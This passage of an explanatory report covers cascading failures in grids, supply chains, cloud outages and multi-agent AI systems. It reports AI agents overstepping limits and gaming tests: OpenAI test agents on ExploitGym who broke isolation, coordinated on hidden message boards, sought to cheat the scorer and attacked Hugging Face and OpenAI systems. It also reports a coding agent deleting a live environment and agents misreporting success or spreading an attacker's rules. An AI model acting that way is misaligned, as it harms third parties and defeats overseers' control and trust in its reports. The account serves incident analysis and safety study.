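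Regulators have begun to respond. In Texas, rules that require large users to stay connected through brief disturbances took effect on 1 August 2026. On 16 July, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. PJM expected this first set to leave out minimum requirements for staying connected, which would follow in 2027. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal is meant to keep data centres connected during disturbances (PJM, 2026).

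The devices in these events were protective controls with fixed settings, not AI agents, although some of the buildings presumably run AI models. The events still show what can happen when devices automatically react in the same way and each owner has chosen that reaction to protect only itself.

### Failures that pass between networks

Computers need electricity, and operators use computers to control the grid. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) describes how a failure could spread between the two. One power station fails, the servers it supplies go down, and the power stations that those servers control shut down in turn, until more than half of the system has no power.

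*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., *Nature*, 2010) calculates how much mutual dependence weakens two networks. In its model, each part of one network has a particular partner in the other. A part works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

Suppose each part has k links on average, placed at random. In a single network, the share P of parts that belong to the main body satisfies

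P = 1 − e^(−kP),

which is the equation for the size of a cascade again, with a different meaning. In a pair of dependent networks, a part needs a connection in both, so the two chances multiply:

P = (1 − e^(−kP))².

A single network has a main body whenever k, the average number of links per part, is above 1, but a dependent pair needs k to be above about 2.45. As a single network loses links, its main body shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas a dependent pair drops abruptly from about half of its parts working just above the threshold to none just below it.

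For example, suppose both networks have three links per part. Alone, either would keep a main connected body until it had lost two-thirds of its parts at random. When they depend on each other, losing about 18 per cent of the parts in one is enough to break up both. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected parts protects a single network against random failures but makes a dependent pair more vulnerable. One reason is that a well-connected part in one network may depend on a poorly connected part in the other.

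The model exaggerates the danger for real infrastructure because it includes no slack. In July 2026, batteries and generators kept the data centres computing when they left the grid. Electricity also follows physical laws that a count of links ignores, as the Spanish voltage shows. The result is most useful as a warning against checking networks only separately, because two networks can each look robust while the pair is close to collapse. This could also apply to AI agents that all need the same payment service or cloud provider and cannot work without it.

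### How orders swing in a supply chain

Supply chains fail more slowly than power grids, but a small change can still grow as it moves along the chain. In the *bullwhip effect*, orders swing more widely at each step away from the customer. Suppose a bakery buys flour from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from a mill and the mill buys grain. Each business aims to hold stock equal to its own sales in the latest week, and every order arrives within the week. In week 2, the bakery's weekly bread sales rise from 100 sacks' worth of flour to 110 and stay there.

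| Week | Bread sold | Bakery's order | Wholesaler's order | Mill's grain order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In week 2 the bakery orders 110 sacks to replace what it sold and 10 more to raise its stock. The wholesaler's sales rise by 20, so it orders 20 more than it sold. The mill's sales then rise by 40, so it orders 40 more than it sold. A 10 per cent rise in bread sales becomes an 80 per cent rise in grain orders, followed by a fall to 40 per cent below the starting level, even though nobody has made a mistake. Real deliveries take longer, which makes the swings worse.

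The growth at each step resembles a reproduction number, but it multiplies the size of the disturbance, not the number of businesses affected. If the wholesaler and the mill could see bread sales and kept a week's worth of those sales in stock, the three orders in week 2 would be 120, 130 and 140 sacks, and all would return to 110 in week 3. Each business would then add 10 sacks to the swing instead of doubling it.

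Since the 1990s, researchers have identified four causes of these swings in orders: reacting to sales figures, combining purchases into occasional large orders, buying early when prices change, and asking for extra when goods are scarce and suppliers ration them. The rival bakeries' agents add to the swings when they order early because the price of flour is rising.

### AI agents in the beer game

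The *beer game*, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, was designed to show this effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players pay for unsold stock and late deliveries, and they try to keep the total cost low.

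Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language-model agents and compared the results with those of more than 100 students who had played the game under the same conditions. Without special preparation, agents using GPT-5 mini had costs 33 per cent lower than the student teams, and agents using Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model, had costs 77 per cent lower. With extra information and spending limits, the best agents saved 80 per cent.

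The runs behind these averages differed widely, even though Long and colleagues changed nothing between them. They played 25 weeks of the game 30 times with each model.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
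| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The reported savings imply that the student teams' average cost was between about 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini therefore beat the students on average, but its worst run was worse than a typical student team's.

Long and colleagues call this problem the *agent bullwhip*. The retailer's orders varied little from run to run, but the distributor's and factory's varied a lot, and the variation grew as the weeks passed. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents created the swings themselves. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not help. The models repeatedly made the same errors, such as overreacting to late deliveries or ignoring goods already on the way.

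Simple limits worked better. Giving the agents a fixed budget, so that they could not order more than they could pay for, cut costs by 25 per cent with GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent with Llama, but only 3 per cent with Qwen. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 18 per cent with GPT-5 mini, 25 per cent with Llama and 7 per cent with Qwen. The more advanced models benefited more from the current figure alone than from a longer history with an analysis of it.

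Extra training stabilised the orders most, but it worked well only when all four roles shared one model that learned from the results of the whole chain. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the variation fell only mildly and the extreme orders continued. Separate companies would usually be in this second situation, because they have little reason to show each other their costs.

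In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), language-model agents also produced the bullwhip effect, partly because they planned only a short way ahead. They did worse when they pursued their own interests and better when they shared information. Their decisions were more stable than people's, but this does not contradict the instability that Long and colleagues found. An agent can be steadier than a person and still vary too much for a company to rely on.

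The beer game is also an easy test in some ways. It has four players in a line, with no rival buyers, changing prices or false news. It is famous, so the models' training data may include descriptions of it, including its usual jump in demand from four units to eight.

### Would automated buying make supply chains more fragile?

Agents that order more often could spread an ordering error more quickly. In the flour example, the swing takes several weeks to settle only because everyone orders once a week. If agents ordered every hour, it could pass through the chain within hours. The lorries would not leave any earlier, however, so people would have about as long as before to cancel a mistaken order.

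Frequent ordering is most dangerous when an agent ignores goods that are already on the way. Suppose a bakery is 50 sacks of flour short and deliveries take two weeks. A buyer who checks stock once a week and forgets the earlier order will have ordered 100 sacks by the time the first delivery arrives. An agent that makes the same error every day will have ordered 700. An agent that counts the earlier order will buy 50 sacks once, however often it checks. For such an agent, frequent ordering may even dampen the swings, because it replaces occasional large purchases with many small ones.

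Sharing information would also help, as the example and the experiments suggest, but it would create a new common cause of failure. If the wholesaler, the mill and their competitors all read the same sales figures, one wrong number would reach them all at once, much as the false comments did in Ross and colleagues' simulated market.

Agents might create a slower danger by running down stocks to save money. Competition pushes companies to do this even without AI. When demand for cars collapsed in 2020, carmakers let their computer chip contracts lapse. By the time buyers returned, the chip factories had given the capacity to more profitable products, and the carmakers had too few chips in stock to keep production going.

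Standard inventory theory shows why a good buying agent could make this worse. Let h be the cost of holding one unfilled sack's worth of spare flour for a week, and b the cost of being one sack short. A business that sets its stock afresh each week minimises its own costs if it runs out in a share of weeks equal to

h / (h + b).

If h is £1 and b is £19, the bakery should run out in one week in 20. But if each missing sack also costs the bakery's customers £80, running out in one week in 100 would minimise the combined cost. An agent that correctly minimises its owner's costs would therefore keep less stock than the whole chain needs. It might keep even less if it estimated the risk from several years in which no supplier had failed.

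The beer game experiments do not test this danger. Long and colleagues varied customer demand during the extra training but did not make a supplier fail, so the training could reward agents for keeping stocks low without exposing them to the effects of a serious disruption. The trained agents would need a test with that kind of disruption before anyone could call them reliable.

### What AI agents do in both sectors today

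Companies mostly use language models in supply chains for single tasks, such as forecasting demand or suggesting what to reorder, according to Long and colleagues. Supply chains in which agents make all the decisions are still only predicted. Ordinary software has placed routine orders under fixed rules for decades, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, which a fixed rule usually does not.

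Power grids already rely on automatic relays and controls, but the official accounts attribute none of the blackouts or load losses to AI agents. There seems to be no public evidence that language-model agents operate the switches of a large grid. A more immediate proposal is for data centres to cut their electricity use when the grid is under strain. CNA's *Explainer-Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*, from October 2026, describes most such arrangements as pilot projects or one-off deals. In one, OpenAI agreed to cut its use by up to 1,000 MW at a planned site in Georgia.

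That is nearly as much as the 1,260 MW that left the Virginia grid at once in 2024. A planned reduction is safer because the operator asks for it and can prepare. If agents at many sites decided when to cut back, and all responded to the same price or warning, the grid could lose thousands of megawatts of demand without notice, as it did in July 2026. Grid operators could reduce this risk by limiting how fast each site may leave and return, and NERC already recommends such limits for reconnection.

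## How do failures spread through software, and what did the 2026 agent attack show?

Failures can spread through software as quickly as through a power grid, because a program that needs a database stops working as soon as that database becomes unreachable. Engineers have to build in any slack, for example by keeping a copy of the data elsewhere. The large outages of 2024 and 2025 spread among ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began working together and attacked another company.

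### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and software to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in its database service DynamoDB started a disruption that lasted about fourteen and a half hours in its Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to two copies of the same program that interfered with each other.

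Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS updates its entries automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new plan of which machines should receive traffic, and another, the Enactor, writes that plan into the directory. Three Enactors run independently in separate groups of data centres, so the work can continue if one of them fails. The fault needed a particular sequence of events:

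1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and began to apply it, but it ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of the newest.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans, and so deleted the one that was now in use.

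At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the directory entry for DynamoDB became empty and new connections failed. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so staff had to repair the entry by hand. Apart from the delay, which AWS does not explain, each program was doing its normal job. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but it also made this accident possible. Perrow argued that safeguards in nuclear plants can cause accidents in the same way.

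Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued for almost twelve more hours because the first failure had caused others.

The next failure was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. The programs that manage its physical servers must use DynamoDB to confirm every few minutes that they still control each one. While the database was unreachable, these confirmations gradually expired. Virtual computers that were already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a valid confirmation. When DynamoDB came back, the programs tried to renew the confirmations for a huge number of servers at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, and the programs started them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

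An example with invented numbers shows why such a system cannot recover by itself. Suppose the managers can complete 100 renewals a second, work on all of them in parallel, and abandon any that takes longer than five minutes. If 20,000 servers need renewing, all the renewals finish in 200 seconds. If 60,000 servers need renewing, each renewal takes ten minutes, so the managers abandon them all halfway and start again, working at full speed without completing any.

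AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the managers, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a valid confirmation. By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so some new virtual computers started without a working connection. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, added these computers to service too early. Their health checks alternately failed and passed, and an automatic safeguard removed capacity, some of it healthy. Engineers restored that capacity at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the safeguard.

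The outage also disrupted otherwise unrelated services that depended on AWS. It disabled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*, and people who rang companies using Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones. The data-analysis service Redshift looked up user groups in Northern Virginia, so users anywhere in the world could not log in with one kind of account. The designers of AWS's support website had prepared for the component that supplied account information to fail, but not for it to return invalid answers. When it did so after the site had switched to another region as planned, the site locked out legitimate users.

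The outage comes close to a system accident in Perrow's sense. DynamoDB failed too quickly for anyone to step in, but the EC2 managers took more than two and a half hours to lose their confirmations. Engineers might have used that time to prepare a gradual restart if they had known that the recovery itself was dangerous. AWS also owned all the failing parts and could restart any of them, which no single owner in an agent ecosystem could do.

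Two other outages in 2025 followed a similar pattern, according to Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at the network company Cisco, in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). At the internet company Cloudflare, a permissions change caused a database to return duplicate results. One program correctly turned them into a file that was larger than usual, and another correctly rejected the file because it exceeded a size limit.

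### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. The update made the software try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could not restart normally, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost services for hours or days.

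This was a common-mode failure. No computer passed the fault to another, so the reproduction number among the computers was zero. The damage depended on how many machines ran the same software and received the update during those 78 minutes. Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes immediately, whereas restoring DynamoDB's address did not prevent the later failures at AWS.

AI agents could fail through a faulty update to a shared model or through one agent's mistake, which can keep spreading even after someone corrects that agent. The two failures need different responses, and people might not be able to tell at first which one they face.

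### Outages involving AI agents

Some companies now let AI agents change their computer systems. The best-known outages linked to these agents happened at Amazon, which disputes how large a part the agents played.

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. An AWS employee also told the newspaper about a second outage, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer, and called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report and Amazon's replies.

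Amazon blames the December interruption on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one region, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon and the Financial Times's sources partly agree about what happened in December, but they disagree about what to call the cause. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the sources said the agent had the same permissions as the engineer and needed no second person's approval. Amazon points out that a person or an ordinary tool could have made the same mistake with those permissions. But the company later required a colleague to review changes to live systems, which suggests that the missing check mattered, whoever or whatever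 made the change.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website in one week in March 2026. She traces trouble with the site to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old internal wiki. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius" and listed changes made with generative AI among the factors. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed the inaccurate advice, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The old document caused harm when software began to consult it, much as forgotten code did at Knight Capital.

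In these accounts, no failure passed from one agent to another. Vaccaro describes how that might happen, using an invented outage in which each step is plausible. At 2:17 a.m. a database slows down. One agent doubles its capacity, a second takes the extra capacity for waste and starts to remove it, and a third sends more traffic to the database. Two minutes later the database is down, and no agent has recorded an error.

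The Surfing Complexity blog post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, by a reliability engineer, predicts a different kind of accident. Companies will let agents respond first to faults, and one day the agents will make a complicated fault worse by trying to repair it. People will join late and have to understand both the fault and the agents' repairs, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. This is also a forecast, but Knight's staff and the crew at Three Mile Island both made things worse with repairs that looked sensible.

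### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the results of an outside inquiry. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

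The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. All of them used the same internal service to install software, and some discovered that they could leave messages there for one another.

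A small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the resulting message board. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
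|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on an earlier board |
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team notices agents using the board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' heavy use makes the shared service unavailable, and staff find that agents have administrator access |
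| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
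| 21 July | OpenAI makes the link public |

The agents obtained login details for Hugging Face's internal systems, ran their own code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had altered the company's public models and data.

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently. According to OpenAI, the agents wanted to cheat by finding the answers online. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the attack depended on a mistaken belief. The agents had got this belief from the paper that describes the test, and newcomers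 picked it up from the board.

METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts, so its account carries more weight on this point than a company's description of its own agents would alone. But its three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The researchers also had far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

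### How the agents came to act together

Hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before it began. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

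A harmful action can spread widely once each agent persuades more than one other on average, according to Nagaraj and Lee's threshold for plain-language messages. If a message reaches 500 others, just over 1 in 500 need to comply for this to happen. Nobody has measured how often agents on the board complied with a single message, and not every agent read every message. But a shared board reaches so many agents that a harmful action can cross the threshold even if agents usually ignore one another.

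The spread also had a common cause: impossible tasks pushed many agents in the same direction at the same time, even before they had exchanged a message. Only 22 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700)). Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so they were likely to respond alike. Too few agents ran on anything else to show whether a more varied group would have joined as readily.

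Some of the agents' cooperation went beyond a simple cascade. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents agreed on words for claiming work or asking others to stop. Some ruined their own chance of passing the test so that the group could learn from the result.

### Was it a normal accident?

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, compares the attack to the Morris worm. A student released this self-copying program in November 1988 to measure the size of the internet, and a mistake in his code made it spread out of control. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those online. The essay argues that such accidents are essentially inevitable and that society should learn from them. In 1988,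 the worm led to the creation of a permanent emergency response team for computer security.

The essay uses Perrow's term loosely, to mean failures that complex technology will produce sooner or later. It does not examine whether OpenAI's systems were interactively complex or tightly coupled, and it appeared nine days before the detailed reports. It also says the truth came out "weeks later" in a conference talk, although OpenAI had publicly named its agents five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

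The detailed reports support the label in some respects. OpenAI had designed the test runs to be separate, but the software service created a hidden connection between them that nobody intended, like the one between the oil tank and the tanker's pump room. OpenAI lists several causes that had to coincide, including the impossible tasks, the agents' persistence and the messages that drew them away from their work.

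Training also linked the agents in a less visible way. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes used improvised channels to communicate during training and that training had reinforced the habit. Some of the agents that started a new board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the first board existed. Staff had rebuilt the service, but this did not remove what the model had learned. According to METR, similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the cause was probably not specific to OpenAI's test.

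Other evidence counts against the label. Perrow's valves and pumps fail, but they do not look for ways around a barrier. The agents did, and this changes the arithmetic of safeguards. Suppose a gap in a barrier turns up in one attempt out of 10,000. One agent that makes ten attempts will almost certainly miss it. If 1,200 agents make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^12,000 ≈ 0.70,

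and a message board lets all the others use the discovery. These numbers are invented, but they show why a barrier that rarely fails by accident may not hold against many agents searching for a gap.

It is less clear how far the agents chose what they did. Their reasoning included objections that they then set aside, which looks like a choice. But OpenAI had trained its models to work together when they had a tool for it, and METR reports that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, though it did not investigate this. If they did, part of the behaviour was a trained response in a situation the trainers had not foreseen, and the incident would be closer to the accidents Perrow describes than the word "attack" suggests.

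The precautions were also weak in ways that OpenAI could have avoided, so the attack does not fit Perrow's narrower definition. OpenAI had monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents more closely than that of agents in research tests. After the incident, it found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software surrounding its models in commercial products made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, on a situation it already understood, so the size of the effect may not carry over to new situations. But these safeguards already existed, and OpenAI had not used them in the original test.

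OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the warnings that staff missed.

Perrow's theory explains the message board better than it explains the attack. The board emerged from a hidden connection, impossible tasks and a trained habit, and would have been hard to predict. But by July, some staff knew about the agents' messages and others knew that agents had taken control of the shared service. The later attack was mostly a preventable failure to act on what staff already knew.

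### Days without anyone noticing

After reaching the internet, the agents took more than three days to first succeed against Hugging Face. The attack on the company then lasted about two days, and another six days passed before an alert led OpenAI's staff to their agents. For most of that time, people could have acted fast enough to stop the agents. This was an example of a slow cascade that nobody notices, one of the three ways to lose a response window.

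OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the staff who investigated it found both the test run and the message board. But the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the board, or what it meant, when they dealt with the failure of the shared service on 5 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Different people at OpenAI held different parts of the explanation, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island misread their instruments.

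The volume of messages was not the main obstacle either, because any message between agents meant to be isolated was a sign that something was wrong. Staff needed the full record only afterwards, to find out what the agents had done. Reading all 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person about 24 working days.

The attack also spread from one company to another, and neither could see all of it. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI could have stopped all of them at once, but it did not know they were attacking anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

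When Hugging Face's staff were investigating the attack, they submitted its records to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and it helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Speed mattered more in some stretches of the attack. On 11 July, an agent first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 a.m. UTC. By 5:04, 26 minutes later, working login details were on the message board. On 19 July, the agents were attacking OpenAI's systems. The decisive alert came at 12:03 p.m., and staff began to stop the test at 5:37 p.m. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets and gained full control of a group of OpenAI's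 servers.

OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company built the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and the 27 June alert had reached a person without stopping anything. The new rules therefore also cover the decision to pause. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

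A response that took an hour would have been too slow to keep the login details off the message board on 11 July. But the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines at 4:07 p.m., more than eleven hours after the first disclosure. If somebody at OpenAI had noticed that disclosure and followed these rules, they would have had ample time to stop the agents first.

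## What happens in experiments with groups of language-model agents?

Investigators had to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face from records. In an experiment, researchers can watch the agents from the beginning and change one condition at a time. Errors do pass between agents in such experiments, but a single agent would also have produced many of the failures.

### Six agents with real tools

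Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents for two weeks. Each agent could run commands freely on its own virtual computer and had an email account, access to a group chat, and files that served as its memory. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The researchers wanted to find out which serious failures were possible, so the study did not measure how common those failures are.

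Eight of the eleven main cases needed only one agent. For example, an agent called Ash agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. Ash had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, so with that person's approval it wiped its own email setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the online mailbox. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number but handed over the full email that contained it. A researcher took control of Ash by opening a new private chat under the owner's display name and got it to delete its memory files.

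Any of these failures could start a cascade. False reports of success are especially dangerous in a group because other agents may act on them.

Other failures did need a second agent. In one test, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), roughly the length of a short novel. The loop was slow and cost little, but it had no end point. In another test, Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash described the mistake correctly but did not step in, and Flux corrected itself after about six minutes.

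The case closest to a cascade began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash followed the new rules and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent Jarvis the link without being asked. Shapira and colleagues describe this as extending the attacker's control to a second agent, but they do not describe Jarvis obeying the rules, so the fault spread only one step.

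Two agents can also confirm each other's mistake. A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both rightly refused to believe this, but they checked by asking that same account, and then treated each other's agreement as further proof. If someone had stolen the account, both would have been wrong for the same reason, a common-mode failure.

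### How many failures come from interaction?

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) annotated records of more than 1,600 runs from seven popular systems for building agent teams, and found 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of each category, based on more than 200 records, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists examples of the failures.

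| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 42% | An agent ignores its instructions or repeats steps |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent withholds information, ignores another agent or acts against its own reasoning |
| Checking of results | 21% | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong answer |

The name of the middle category overstates the role of interaction. A single agent can produce most of the failures in it, such as acting against its own reasoning or drifting away from the task. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the scheme to its own agents, 32.3 per cent of the failures fell into this category, but withheld information and ignored input, the two kinds that clearly need another agent, made up only 2.7 per cent. These figures come from one system, and the two kinds may be more common in teams whose agents communicate more.

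Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures, because capable agents can still fail in a badly organised group. The large share of design failures is encouraging for a company that builds its own team of agents, since it can change the design, but nobody is in a position to redesign an agent ecosystem.

Catalogues of failures also cannot show how often groups recover. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, used only runs that ended in a wrong answer. The same mistakes may be common in runs that ended in a correct answer.

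### More links bring more checking and more errors

An agent that hears from many others can compare more answers, but it can also pick up more errors. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, worked out when a group can have enough links between agents to check answers without having so many that errors multiply.

To model checking, suppose each agent's own answer is right with probability p, and each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and those of the k agents it is linked to. If the answers are independent and p is above one half, more links make the vote more accurate. The smallest number of links that reaches the owner's target accuracy is k*. If p is 0.65 and the target is 90 per cent, k* is 16.

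For the spreading part, let τ be the average number of times an affected agent passes a false claim along each of its links before it is corrected. Let q be the probability that an agent adopts the claim when it receives it. The reproduction number is then R = qτk, and it stays below 1 if k is less than 1/(qτ). The group can meet both requirements only if

k* ≤ k < 1 / (qτ).

Each agent needs enough links to catch mistakes, but few enough that one mistake leads to fewer than one more on average. Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents and τ = 0.12. If agents adopt one false claim in three, any number of links from 16 to 24 works. If they adopt two in three, they can safely have at most 12 links, which is too few for the network to be accurate enough. Uneven networks make the problem harder because the spectral radius of the table of links replaces k, the number of links per agent,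 and is never smaller than the average number of links.

The upper limit depends on the assumption that every new link carries as much traffic as the existing ones, so that more links mean more exposure. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication, b, among its links, R equals qb however many links there are. A shared message board resembles the first case, because posting a message takes the sender the same effort whether ten agents read it or a thousand.

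The lower limit assumes that the agents' answers are independent, which is not true of copies of one model. Each extra link between copies would add almost no checking but would still carry errors. A group running on one model may therefore have no safe number of links, even where the condition appears to allow one.

Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of grok-4.3. They planted a false answer to an invented two-choice question in one agent and counted how many others accepted it. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and every false report from another agent carried a reliability of 0.80. The first result below is averaged over 36 questions and the second over 12.

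| Links per agent | Agents misled directly by the first | Share of the other five ever misled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

A third of the agents that saw the false answer accepted it, regardless of the number of links. This is because two of the six private sources were less reliable than 0.80, and the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it is weak evidence of how easily agents mislead one another when their sources have no stated reliability.

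It also shows why a reproduction number from the first round can mislead. With five links the number was 1.67, well above 1, but the false answer never spread beyond the first round because at most two of the other agents could ever accept it, and the first agent reached both directly.

### How team structure affects errors

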